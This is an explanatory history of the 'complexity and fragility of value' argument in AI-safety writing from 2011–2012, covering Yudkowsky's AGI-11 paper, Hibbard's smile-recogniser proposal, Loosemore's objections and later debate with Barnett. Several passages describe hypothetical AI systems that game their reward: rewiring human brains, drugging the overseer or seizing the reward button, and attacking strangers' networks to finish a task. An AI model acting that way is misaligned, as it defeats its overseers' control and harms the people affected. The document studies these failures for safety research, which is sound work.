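# Complexity of Value in Academic Papers on AGI and Machine Ethics, 2011–2012

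## The claim before 2011 and the papers that restated it

Complexity of value is the claim that no short specification captures what human beings care about. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for it in blog posts in the late 2000s, as a warning to anyone who hoped to give a very powerful machine a simple goal, such as making people happy, and trusted that good results would follow. He was a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a California organization founded in 2000 and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Its stated mission was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society. In 2011 and 2012 the claim was restated for academic readers, in a conference paper by Yudkowsky and a book chapter by his colleagues Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm.

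### Two claims that often travel together

*Complexity of value*, a reference article on LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's blogging, distinguishes two claims. Complexity of value means that human preferences do not reduce to a few simple rules. A person who wants to stay alive also wants friends, truth and some adventure, and would not give up the rest for bare survival. Fragility of value means that leaving out even a small part of the rules could produce a result most people would find unacceptable, just as dialling nine of the ten digits of a friend's telephone number correctly does not reach someone who is 90 percent like your friend.

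Complexity and fragility are separate properties, and neither implies the other. A telephone number is only ten digits long, but one wrong digit makes it useless, so it is fragile without being complex. A long shopping list is complex but not fragile, because a shopper who forgets the mustard can still make dinner. The warning about machines depends on both claims. If human values were complex but not fragile, a rough approximation would give a roughly good future. If they were fragile but simple, programmers could write them down exactly and check every line.

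LessWrong's contributors state the complexity claim in terms of algorithmic (Kolmogorov) complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has very low complexity, because one line of code prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. On this reading, a program that sorted good outcomes from bad ones as people do would have to be long. A second LessWrong article, also titled *Complexity of value*, says less formally that the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value will not fit into one page of Python code. The article also concedes that nobody can establish this definitively without first settling what makes a value judgement correct.

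The program has to include a set of intrinsic goods, which are things people value for themselves and not for what they bring about. Most people want friendship for itself but want money for the sake of something else. The distinction matters because behaviour can be far more varied than the goals behind it. The desire to survive generates countless actions and sub-goals, but one rule can summarize them all, so their variety is not evidence for complexity of value. The claim requires many separate intrinsic goods. LessWrong's contributors expect humans to have many because natural selection gave humans a collection of drives that now operate independently of the reproductive pressures that produced them. The contributors also allow that only some of what people value may be morally relevant, and that this part may be simple.

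A utility function is the usual way to write down the goal of an idealised machine. It gives each outcome a number, and the machine takes the action with the highest expected number. For a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, the stock example in this literature, the number is the count of paperclips. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) uses the term for a function over states of the world, in contrast to the reward signal of the reinforcement learning agents of its day, which an agent might hijack instead of doing its task.

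### "Value is Fragile"

The best-known wording of the fragility claim is in Yudkowsky (2009), *Value is Fragile*, a post of 29 January 2009 on the blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless a goal system with detailed, reliable inheritance from human "morals and metamorals" shapes it. Metamorals are, roughly, the standards people use to criticise and revise their morals.

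Yudkowsky supported this with three imagined minds, each of which has nearly all of human value but lacks one piece. The first lacks boredom, so it finds a single best experience and replays it forever. The second has the feelings humans most enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. The third places no value on conscious experience. It makes genuine discoveries, but no one is there to enjoy them, though he admitted that he did not quite know whether such a mind is possible.

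His conclusion is more careful than the title. He held that there is more than one value whose loss alone would be fatal, not that every omission would be. This conclusion still depends heavily on his examples, in each of which he asks readers to imagine a future and notice that they dislike it. The examples give little evidence about how many of our values are critical in this way, or about what happens when a machine has a value slightly wrong rather than missing altogether.

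Yudkowsky addressed some objections. One is that any sufficiently intelligent mind would see that endless repetition is stupid, and stop. He answered in terms of the trade-off between exploring new options and exploiting known ones, arguing that most machines that maximise a fixed utility function would explore only as far as was efficient, then repeat the best option they had found. He considered the desire for novelty for its own sake a peculiarity that evolution happened to produce in humans. He also addressed readers who think it provincial to bind the future to human tastes, and who would welcome alien civilisations with their own goals. Yudkowsky did not object to that hope, but argued that the wish for a strange and varied universe is itself a human value, and that a machine without it would have no reason to create such a universe.

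Most of the argument, though, is in Yudkowsky's other posts. He estimated that the thesis relied on 75 percent of what he had written for the blog, said that summarising those posts would take more than a day, and assumed for the time being that his audience had read them. A philosopher or computer scientist who had read only this post could assess little beyond its conclusion and examples.

### Friendly AI

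Before the post, Yudkowsky had already used the term Friendly AI to mean an artificial intelligence that acts benevolently, in a long design document called *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). By the time of Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), the term referred to the problem of ensuring that creating a generally intelligent, self-improving and eventually superintelligent system turns out well.

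Two further ideas explain why people thought the problem was pressing. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent a mind is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The second is the intelligence explosion, in which machines clever enough to improve themselves would keep finding further improvements and soon far surpass human intelligence. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed this idea in 1965, and Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues restated it for the institute in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010).

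LessWrong's contributors combine orthogonality with complexity of value to infer that a random AGI would be very unlikely to pursue human values. The inference is a little too easy, because nobody proposes to pick a machine's goals at random, and designers would try to get them right. The threat to a careful designer is fragility, the chance that a sincere attempt leaves out something that matters.

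### Builders and ethicists

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can learn and act across roughly the whole range of tasks that humans can. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, contrast it with Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion but could not play checkers. They describe AGI research as a subfield "only just coalescing". AGI researchers had held their own conferences since 2008, and the Kurzweil Library's *The Future of Machine Intelligence* (2009) reports their aim as creating thinking machines "at the human level and ultimately beyond". The conferences were for people who build things, and in AGI-10's *Extension* (2010), a notice about deadlines, the organisers invited live demonstrations of AGI, with or without an accompanying paper.

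This audience had already encountered the claim. Ben Goertzel, who helped found the conferences and also advised the Singularity Institute, disagreed with it in a 2010 blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He reconstructed the institute's argument as ending in a superhuman machine out of harmony with "the complex, fragile human value system". He granted that the argument made sense given its premises, but he did not accept them.

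Machine ethics is the academic study of how to make machines act ethically. *Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2014) describes a boom in such work over the preceding decade, under names that included robot ethics, computer ethics and machine morals. Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen edited the papers of a symposium on machine ethics hosted in autumn 2005 by AAAI, the main American association for AI research. In 2011 the two Andersons published an anthology, *Machine Ethics*, with Cambridge University Press. The machines in question were modest, such as MedEthEx, one of the trio's projects, a program to advise health workers on dilemmas like whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment.

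An error in a program like that does limited harm, and a person can correct it. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) made this the centre of their criticism in *Machine ethics and superintelligence*. They observed that machine ethicists typically assumed agents less capable than humans, which people would develop step by step and keep within human society. They agreed that these assumptions described the near future well and made the design problem much simpler, but the assumptions need not hold for machines with human-level or greater abilities. The institute's argument therefore needed readers who would consider the ethics studied by machine ethicists together with the powerful machines studied by AGI researchers.

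### Why a blogging institute wanted academic papers

In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the institute. According to the notes Karnofsky (2011) published, they listed publication among their main activities, "to improve our prestige & engagement with the broader intellectual community". Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were looking for places that might publish the group's ideas. Yudkowsky planned to attend AGI-11, that year's AGI conference, hoping to make contacts for a future team that would build a Friendly AI.

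In the conversation, Karnofsky accepted many of the institute's most controversial views, including that an unfriendly AI could threaten human existence. He had reservations because the people best placed to judge the arguments mostly ignored them, and because the institute's few publications were in philosophy and, in his opinion, of questionable relevance. The staff replied that trying to publish in traditional academic journals was one of the challenges they had set themselves to prove their worth.

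Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the institute, had a different reason to want specialists to see the ideas. In a May 2011 conversation that he and Karnofsky edited together (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), he said that the institute's most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI, and that the AI developers he had talked to were not necessarily aware of the problem.

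By August 2011, publication was first on the Singularity Institute's list of priorities for 2011–2012. The institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) justifies publication partly as direct progress on the mission and partly by its practical benefits, since more research brings credibility, which brings money and talented collaborators. The plan does not list having the argument checked by hostile experts as a reason, although any serious submission would invite it.

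### The papers in order

The two main texts came at the end of a run of smaller ones.

- October 2009: Shulman and colleagues contributed two three-page papers to the Asia-Pacific Computing and Philosophy Conference in Tokyo, the critique of machine ethics above and *Which consequentialism?* (2009). In the latter they listed the "free variables" that theories judging acts by their results leave open, and urged machine ethicists to draw on moral psychology.
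- 2010: At the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy, Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, examined three ways in which greater intelligence might make a machine kinder, and found each of them insufficient or unlikely without deliberate design.
- 2010: Nick Tarleton wrote a paper for the institute presenting coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI act on what humanity would want on reflection, as an approach to machine ethics.
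- January 2011: Yudkowsky spoke at the Winter Intelligence Conference in Oxford. Tallinn recalled that Moshe Looks, Google's lead AGI developer, told AI developers there that they "really should listen" to him. Looks was one of the three editors of the AGI-11 proceedings.
- August 2011: Yudkowsky's paper appeared at AGI-11, filling six pages of the proceedings.
- 18 November 2011: Muehlhauser and Helm (2011), in *The Singularity and Machine Ethics*, announced their chapter with an abstract on the blog of the planned book. They also circulated the text on LessWrong under the heading *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, 'The Singularity and Machine Ethics'*, where one version carries the date 26 February 2012. A reader there complained that it spent a long time on the problem and very little on what a solution would look like.
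- May 2012: Bostrom's paper on orthogonality came out in the journal *Minds and Machines*. In a footnote Bostrom warned that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a machine human-respecting goals, and referred readers to Yudkowsky's 2011 work on that difficulty.
- 2012: Springer published the book, in which the editors, Eden, Moor and colleagues, in *Singularity Hypotheses*, followed most chapters with a short response by another scholar. Muehlhauser and Helm have chapter 6, with a reply by the philosopher Jordi Vallverdú. Yudkowsky has a chapter of his own, "Friendly Artificial Intelligence".

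Both main texts circulate under two titles, which has made them harder to trace. Yudkowsky noted in the abstract of his conference paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, that it was a much-shortened version of a paper on the institute's website. The longer paper is titled *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter is titled "The Singularity and Machine Ethics" in the printed book, but the institute's own edition, with what the institute calls minor changes, is titled *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. The citation at the front of that edition lists the chapter in the Springer volume under the new title, although the volume's table of contents has only the old one.

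## Whether a machine would take its goal exactly as written

Both main texts assume that a very capable machine will pursue the goal its makers gave it, even if they meant something else. Muehlhauser and Helm build this assumption into an imaginary genie that takes every instruction literally. Yudkowsky argues for it in the longest part of his printed paper. The rest of the case depends on it, because if a machine reliably worked out what its makers meant and did that, they could give it a one-line instruction, and it would not matter how long a full list of human values was.

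### The program and the servant

Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* appeared in *Artificial General Intelligence*, the AGI-11 proceedings edited by Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks (2011). The paper opens with a story from a website that collects computing blunders. A beginning student asks for help with a short program that should calculate a grocery bill but always prints zeroes. The program reads in the quantities and prices, prints the totals, and only then calculates them. When the helper points this out, the student objects that the right answer is logical and the computer should put the instructions in the right order.

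The program has a second mistake, which neither person in the story mentions. One line adds the number of carrots to the price of a carrot instead of multiplying them. For four apples at 2 each and three carrots at 5 each, the correct bill is 23, but a computer that did as the student wished and only reordered the instructions would print 16. To fix the carrot line as well, it would have to know what a grocery bill is, so even in a program of ten instructions the student was relying on more unstated knowledge than he realised.

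Yudkowsky thought the makers of an AGI would be in the student's position. People who do not program tend to picture a computer as a servant who obeys orders without question. Yudkowsky thought there was no servant to receive the orders, because "the AI simply is the code". Nobody inside the machine reads the program and notices that it will lead to something its programmers would hate.

Yudkowsky then used the same argument against Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, who had written in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that no purely technical strategy could keep advanced machines friendly, because a greater intelligence would always get around the measures of a lesser one. Yudkowsky replied that this, too, assumes a hidden occupant whose own desires the program frustrates. He asked readers to imagine offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse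 it, because he does not want people to die and can foresee what the pill would do. In the same way, a machine that can rewrite itself would ordinarily keep its present goals, because changing them would make those goals less likely to be achieved. Yudkowsky cited the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who had listed the preservation of preferences among the "basic AI drives", and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself.

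Yudkowsky argued that there is no "ghost in the machine", an imaginary occupant who could reject the machine's goal. Without one, a machine would not rebel against the right goal, but it also would not hand back a wrong one for correction. He thought designers could take real advantage of the fact that a machine would keep the right goal. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they could tell from the code that it was playing to win. The comparison assumes that an AGI would also have a goal that its programmers wrote down and could inspect.

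The obvious remedy is to have the machine check its program against its makers' intentions. Yudkowsky called something along these lines an extremely good idea, but pointed out that programmers would have to write the checking code too. They can get an instruction to "do what I mean" wrong like any other code. If they told the machine to maximise their satisfaction with its program, for example, it might score higher by rewiring their brains than by changing anything in the program.

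### Smiling faces and G0034

Yudkowsky's main example was a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In *Super-intelligent machines* (2001), Hibbard suggested giving machines an innate love for all humans. Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their emotional values, so that human happiness rewarded them and human unhappiness punished them. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that a superintelligence built to value smiles would fill its region of the universe with tiny molecular smiley-faces.

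He explained this with a small training exercise. A programmer shows an AI a smiling man, a cat, a frowning woman, a smiling woman and a snow-topped mountain, and marks the first and fourth as positive. Many rules fit those five labels, and some of them would also label a molecular smiley-face as positive. A million more examples would not rule out every such rule if none of the examples resembled the things a superintelligence could later build.

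Yudkowsky borrowed here from *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), AI researcher Drew McDermott's critique of his own field. McDermott complained that programmers gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and then credited the programs with whatever the names suggested. He advised them to use a meaningless label like G0034 and see whether they could still convince anyone that the program understood something. Yudkowsky applied this to the category the AI learns from the photographs. A programmer who calls it HAPPINESS reads into it everything people know about happiness, and easily forgets that the machine has only learned to tell some pictures from others. If the category were called G0034, nobody would propose producing as much of it as possible before finding out what it contains.

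People overlook strange ways of satisfying a goal for a related reason. In an email to Hibbard titled *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that people measure stupidity by distance from what they are looking for, because they use all their intelligence to find things that suit them. Someone asked how to produce more smiles thinks of jokes, holidays and good news. Paralysing people's facial muscles in a smile would also work, but it hardly comes to mind because nobody who wants people to be happy would look for such a plan. A machine that ranks plans only by the number of smiles has no basis for excluding it.

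A machine can also change things that its goal leaves out. The printed paper gives the example of Deep Blue, whose play kept changing the number of pieces on black squares even though its goal did not refer to that number. Similarly, for a machine that valued only life and happiness, it might be efficient to alter people's brains so that they no longer needed freedom to be happy.

The smiling-face argument combines two separate failures. In the first, the machine draws the boundary in the wrong place and counts molecular smiley-faces as smiles. Yudkowsky words this cautiously, writing that the simplest boundary "may not exclude" them. In the second, the boundary is exactly where the programmer wanted it, but the machine still fills the galaxy with as many smiling human faces as the available matter allows. This failure requires only a machine that maximises a sign of happiness without limit,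 after which the sign no longer indicates happiness. It is the better supported of the two, and the harder one for a more intelligent machine to avoid.

### Hibbard's side

The 2011 paper quotes one paragraph of Hibbard's reply and dates it to 2004, but Hibbard wrote it in June 2006, during an exchange on several mailing lists about a draft book chapter in which Yudkowsky had used the same example. Yudkowsky said he had singled out Hibbard because the book's editors wanted him to quote specific people. He added that Hibbard had put the idea in a peer-reviewed journal, although Hibbard calls the article a column.

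Hibbard (2006), under the same heading, *Re: Two draft papers*, made three complaints on 5 June. The first was that Yudkowsky had followed the quotation with a story about a failed US Army neural network, a kind of system that Hibbard had never proposed to use. The second was that Yudkowsky had assumed a poor implementation, although anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognised happiness more accurately than a human being. The third was that Yudkowsky had ignored a 2004 paper in which Hibbard replaced the fixed recogniser with one that would go on learning, with people's agreement as its reward. Two days later Hibbard explicitly repudiated the hard-wired version.

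Hibbard's strongest charge, in his public statement *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), was that the scenario contradicts itself because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley-face from a human face.

Yudkowsky answered on 12 June by distinguishing between telling things apart and sorting them as someone wants. Any competent system can tell a smiley-face from a smiling woman because the images differ, but the images don't determine whether the two belong in the same category. His example was the army network that, in a much-repeated story of doubtful origin, was supposed to detect camouflaged tanks but learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones. If the army had wanted a weather detector, it could have used the same photographs and labels, and a network that learned to find tanks would have looked stupid instead. More computing power does not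 supply the missing information, which is what the trainers had in mind.

Hibbard replied that people constantly depend on shared classifications and agree almost unanimously on what counts as human. He wrote that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to classify as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. That is plausible, but it depends heavily on the condition about reward. Yudkowsky had already raised the difficulty that a machine rewarded for signs of agreement might build tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!"

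The charge of contradiction fails against the 2001 proposal. In that design, simple machines first learn to recognise happiness and the intelligent machine inherits the result, so its own understanding of faces, however good, never affects its reward. The charge has more force against the later design, in which recognition improves along with the machine's other abilities. By 2011 Yudkowsky had known for five years that Hibbard had abandoned the hard-wired version. He had offered to mention the newer design in a footnote to the book chapter, but the conference paper has no such note. He saw no relevant difference between the two designs and thought the 2001 paragraph was clearer to outsiders.

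Hibbard also asked for a fairer test. He said that if Yudkowsky had to use an example, it should be a machine that classified emotions as people do, kept relearning how to do so, and modelled what made each person happy in the long term. It should also average happiness instead of adding it up, give unhappiness extra weight, and count the dead as maximally unhappy so that it had no motive to kill unhappy people. Yudkowsky dismissed this as rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic and did not work through it, so he never showed that the best version of Hibbard's idea would fail. However, Hibbard's list gives some support to the claim that values are complex, since the original goal was to make people happy and most of the additions rule out some disastrous way of doing so.

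Commentators disagreed about whether the 2001 proposal was a fair target. Yudkowsky retold the exchange in a blog post, *Magical Categories*, and insisted that the idea was not a straw man, because Hibbard had gone on to write a whole book about it. A commenter quoted in a LessWrong thread on *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, the longer version of the 2011 paper, argued instead that even Hibbard had complex goals in mind, although he had not explained them well. Hibbard moved some way towards Yudkowsky's position in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), where he acknowledged a mistake in the original article. According to *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, Hibbard's list of his writings, he won the Singularity Institute's prize for the best AGI safety paper in December 2012, for more formal work on the problem, and became one of the institute's research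 associates.

### Loosemore's objection

Richard Loosemore, of Wells College in New York State, developed Hibbard's objection from a few sentences into a full paper, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). He also criticised Muehlhauser for a scenario in which a machine told to maximise happiness rewires people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore wrote that we would doubt the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, so it is odd to call a machine that proposes it superintelligent.

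Loosemore quoted from the longer version of Yudkowsky's paper, which criticizes Hibbard more bluntly than the printed one. Yudkowsky says there that Hibbard seems to find it self-evident that no superintelligence would misread code whose purpose is obvious, and that even competent programmers slip back into imagining a ghost in the machine when they discuss AGI. Loosemore replied that checking the code requires no ghost, only another part of the program that compares the goal with what the programmers said they intended. He also questioned the example of the rewired brains, asking why a machine that has to consult its programmers before it acts would operate on them before asking.

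The question is a good one, but it changes the example. Yudkowsky's machine was maximising a quantity, the programmers' satisfaction, and surgery is one way to raise it. Loosemore's machine follows a procedure of asking first. A machine that really followed this procedure would also have to ask about the surgery. The 2011 paper's only objection to that design is its general warning that programmers might write it badly.

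Loosemore's deeper complaint was about what he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He thought the disaster scenarios assumed a machine that cannot question its reasoning once it reaches a conclusion. But in his view, any intelligent machine would know that its abstract concepts have blurred edges, its probabilities contain errors, and its searches have to be cut short for lack of time. Suppose its programmers tell it that the dopamine drip is plainly the result of a design error. The scenario continues only if the machine answers that it does not care. Loosemore found this incoherent, and predicted that such a system would notice the contradiction in its own design and modify itself to be safe.

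He also doubted that anyone would build the kind of machine the scenarios require, one that reasons with explicit statements and computes the expected utility of its options. Nobody had made such a system that came close to general intelligence. He favoured an alternative he called swarm relaxation, which resembles a neural network. Its behaviour comes from many small elements that adjust to one another under weak constraints, and no single line of code holds the goal. He counted the roughly seven billion humans alive as existing systems of this kind.

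### Knowing and caring

Defenders of the premise accept most of what Loosemore says about intelligence. They agree that a superintelligence would understand what its makers meant, perhaps better than the makers did, but they reply that it could understand a wish without being moved by it. If a machine's goal is G0034 and its programmers protest that they wanted happiness, they give it accurate information about themselves, and it may believe them. That information does not change how much G0034 a given plan will produce. The machine knows it is fallible, but it has made no mistake in its reasoning that it could correct.

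People can understand where a desire came from without treating its origin as an instruction. A person who studies biology learns that natural selection shaped sexual desire through its effects on reproduction. Few people respond by resolving to have as many children as they can, and many go on using contraception. Loosemore's seven billion examples therefore count against him here, at least as evidence that intelligence brings a mind's goals into line with the process that produced it.

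Designers could make the programmers' intentions part of the goal. Loosemore's argument would then hold, because evidence that the machine had misunderstood those intentions would give it a reason to change course. But someone would have to specify that goal while the machine was still too limited to help, and do it well enough that the machine would still defer to the right thing once it became superintelligent.

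This reply shows only that intelligence does not guarantee good behaviour. That refutes the claim that the problem will solve itself, but it does not show that designers who try to connect a machine's understanding to its motives will probably fail. The reply also does not refute Loosemore's point about architecture. A single missing line is fatal in a system that maximises one explicit formula, but it may matter much less in a system whose behaviour comes from millions of weak influences. Today's language models are neural networks, and in that respect they resemble his alternative more than they resemble Deep Blue.

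### The test of language models

In 2011 Yudkowsky wrote that an AI would not automatically look over its makers' code, find the mistakes and work out what they had meant. Models now do this every day with code that people give them. Asked to correct the student's grocery program, a current chatbot will move the calculations ahead of the printing and multiply the carrots. But that code does not determine the model's own behaviour. Developers train a language model by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its goals line by line. The scoring is the nearest equivalent of the student's program, and if it rewards the wrong thing, the model learns the wrong thing.

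Developers can, however, use a model's good judgement in the scoring, and the researcher Matthew Barnett made a similar argument in 2023. His argument was about the problem of specifying human values, and he did not accuse Yudkowsky's institute of predicting that machines would fail to understand them. If designers had a function that took a description of an outcome and returned a reliable number for how good it was, in a form that people could inspect and use, they would only have to get a machine to care about that function's output instead of something enormously complicated. The function would be simple to point to even if its contents were complicated. Barnett thought that models like GPT-4 had come much closer to providing such a function than the old arguments led people to expect. He distinguished this from understanding alone, since a machine could understand human values perfectly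 and still be of no use as a judge that people could consult.

Yudkowsky responded in May 2024 that his early writing concerned the complexity of what a machine has to want, and that a machine's being able to predict human preferences does not make them simpler. A perfect judge might help with some approaches, but nobody knows how to make an AI care about any particular thing, including the judge's verdicts. The judge also has to exist physically. If it is a person pressing a button, a powerful machine may discover that drugging the person or seizing the button works just as well. Barnett was more hopeful about supervision. He argued that checking an answer is usually easier than producing one, and that supervisors can use other AI tools to help, so they could stay in control and keep the rewards accurate.

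The 2011 paper supports Yudkowsky's account of what he had claimed. It closes by proposing that an AI learn human values partly by reasoning about how people think, and perhaps eventually by inspecting their brains, which makes sense only if machines can learn what those values are. Barnett has the stronger argument about the smiling faces. Much of that example concerns the difficulty of drawing the right boundary from a limited set of cases. That part of the 2011 argument is now much weaker, because a model trained on a large share of human writing can easily recognise that a molecular smiley-face is not a happy person.

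Yudkowsky's answer also creates a problem for the thesis he was defending. If nobody can make a machine care about any chosen thing, then nobody can give it a simple goal either. A goal that takes only 100 binary digits to write down is simple, but it is one of 2<sup>100</sup> strings of that length, so a random draw would pick it less than once in 10<sup>30</sup> attempts. The complexity of human values matters much only when designers have partial control, enough to instil a short goal but not a long one. The 2011 paper does not address the empirical question of whether training gives them that kind of control.

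Developers may not need to aim for a machine that has human values at all. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues for systems that follow instructions in safe ways. In such a system, the motivation to reject options for going rogue matters most, and long-term goals matter much less. On this view the design tolerates more error, because a machine that reliably refuses to seize power can be somewhat mistaken about what is good without imposing its view on anyone. This is a serious alternative to the maximiser described in 2011, provided the machine still refuses when going rogue would help it complete a task.

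Suppose testers tell a model to break into a practice network, and evidence mounts that the computers belong to strangers. If asked, the model could explain that its developers would not want it to attack strangers. But this knowledge protects the strangers only if it also makes the model stop before finishing the task.

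## Whether human goods are many and irreducible

The makers of a machine that pursues its goal exactly as written are safe only if they can write the right goal. Yudkowsky and his colleagues thought nobody could do this in a few lines, because people care about many things that do not reduce to one another. As evidence, they usually cited a list from a philosophy textbook.

### Frankena's list

William Frankena, a moral philosopher at the University of Michigan, gave the list in the second edition of his *Ethics* (1973). It has eighteen groups of items, two of which end in "etc." It begins with life, consciousness and activity, followed by health, pleasure, happiness, truth and knowledge. It lists beauty and the experience of beauty separately, then virtue, love and friendship, a just distribution of goods, harmony in one's own life, power, self-expression, freedom, security, adventure and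 a good reputation.

Frankena listed eighteen groups of things that people had held to be good in themselves, then asked which of them really were. The list does not name the love and knowledge of God, which some philosophers consider the highest good, because he took "love" and "knowledge" to cover it. He was willing to keep every item, on the understanding that what is good in itself is someone's experience of it. He also thought that such experiences are good because they are enjoyable or involve some kind of excellence, which comes close to reducing the whole list to two properties.

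LessWrong's contributors introduce the same list as things that "many cultures and people seem to value" for their own sake. That is a claim about what people want, whereas Frankena was asking what is worth wanting. If only a few of the many things people want are worth having, a designer would have to decide whether the machine should pursue all of them or only those few.

LessWrong's contributors used the list to argue about the length of a computer program, but Yudkowsky, in his conference paper in the volume edited by Schmidhuber and colleagues, used it mainly to illustrate how a careful person might still omit something. He granted his opponent an exact definition of every item and a set of weights for trading them off against each other. He still thought it would be unwise to build a superintelligence that maximised the total, because nobody had shown that the list was complete, and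 a machine can do great damage to things its goal leaves out.

### One good or several

Value pluralists hold that there are several intrinsic goods, none of which is just a form of another, while monists hold that there is only one. The best-known monists are hedonists, who think that only pleasure and the absence of pain matter in themselves.

G. E. Moore, in *Principia Ethica* (1903), ranked the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful things far above anything else we know of. He also argued that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, which he called the principle of organic unities. W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), counted four intrinsic goods: virtue, pleasure, knowledge, and the allocation of pleasure to those who deserve it. To show that knowledge belonged among them, he asked readers to imagine two universes with equal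 virtue and pleasure, equally well distributed, but with people in one understanding far more about the laws of nature. He thought no one could doubt that the universe with more understanding was better.

Hedonists have a good answer to this. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), argued that common sense praises things like knowledge and freedom roughly in proportion to the happiness they produce. If he was right, our preference for Ross's better-informed universe may be a habit we formed in a world where understanding usually makes people better off, and which we cannot drop just because Ross stipulates that the pleasure is equal.

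LessWrong's contributors test reductions of this kind by asking what else would produce the supposed end. A little more freedom can make a person happier, so an agent that aims only at happiness and can make only small changes to the world may well increase freedom. A much more powerful agent would compare freedom with every other route to happiness, and would end up creating a large number of brains set to maximum happiness. The test shows convincingly that there can be happiness without freedom, but not that anything valuable is lost when freedom is missing, and a committed hedonist will say that nothing is. The pluralist then has to appeal to how bad the result looks, as Muehlhauser and Helm did with several moral theories.

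Some of the apparent variety does disappear under this sort of scrutiny. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that human values are not irreducibly complex, because they have a rational structure that generates many of them from a few. People usually value a flu vaccination because they value not having the flu. We can likewise tell that people would hate a catastrophe nobody has ever expressed an opinion about, because it would destroy things that matter more to them. This structure helps anyone trying to learn what people want, since they need not learn each preference separately. But this only reduces derived values to more basic ones, and pluralists claim only that the basic ones are many. LessWrong's contributors had already set derived values aside with their example of the desire to survive.

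### From a list to a program

The argument that human values are algorithmically complex starts from Frankena's list, which has many items that do not seem to be means to one another. Each item needs a long definition to separate the instances people value from the ones they do not. The conclusion is that no short program captures the whole list.

The philosophical debate covers the claim about means but not the claim about definitions. Ross and Sidgwick could have argued about whether knowledge is good for its own sake without any idea of a computer. The claim about definitions concerns how much information it takes to pick out something like friendship from a description of the physical world, and pluralists had no particular view on that. Ross listed only four goods, but he never tried to estimate how long it would take to define them for a machine.

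Pluralism and algorithmic complexity are independent. A machine might value eighteen kinds of crystal, each for its own sake. Its goods would be many and irreducible, but a chemist could define all of them on a page. Conversely, if hedonism is true and pleasure is the only good, the definition of pleasure might still be enormously long. A hedonist can fully accept Yudkowsky's point in the conference paper that no mathematically simple boundary separates the physical states that amount to the happiness we value from "tiny molecular pleasure centers being endlessly stimulated".

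A rough calculation shows that the number of goods adds little to the length of a description of human values. Giving each of Frankena's eighteen groups a weight with ten binary digits of precision takes 180 digits, or less than 23 bytes. If the goods interact, as Moore thought, and every pair needs its own number, that adds 153 numbers and brings the total to about 214 bytes, which would fit in a short paragraph. Almost all the length has to come from defining the goods.

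Finding the right weights is hard. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which cites both main texts for the claim that values are complex, notes that even someone using only 24 criteria could not determine precisely how an option scores on each, and that the criteria may not simply add up. There may also be no correct weights to find. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that utility functions are problematic when a system must pursue several objectives that do not reduce to each other. He draws on ethicists' proofs that certain sets of plausible principles for ranking outcomes are inconsistent. A strict pluralist should therefore hesitate to assume, as Yudkowsky did for the sake of argument, that a single number can represent how good an outcome is.

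The best illustration of the definitions in the literature is an imaginary conversation in the longer LessWrong article. A programmer asks an AI for worthwhile happiness, and the AI offers a universe full of tiny learning algorithms receiving high rewards. After the programmer explains, it offers a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more explanation, a person in a perfect simulation. The programmer has to add that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship a good one. None of the programmer's answers follows from the earlier ones, so each makes the specification longer. The article compares this with trying to write a rule by hand for recognising pictures of cats, which nobody can do. The comparison is apt, but it also suggests a solution, since programmers solved the cat problem by letting networks learn from examples. The complexity claim,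 as LessWrong's contributors define it, applies only to a machine that gets no further information from humans once it is finished.

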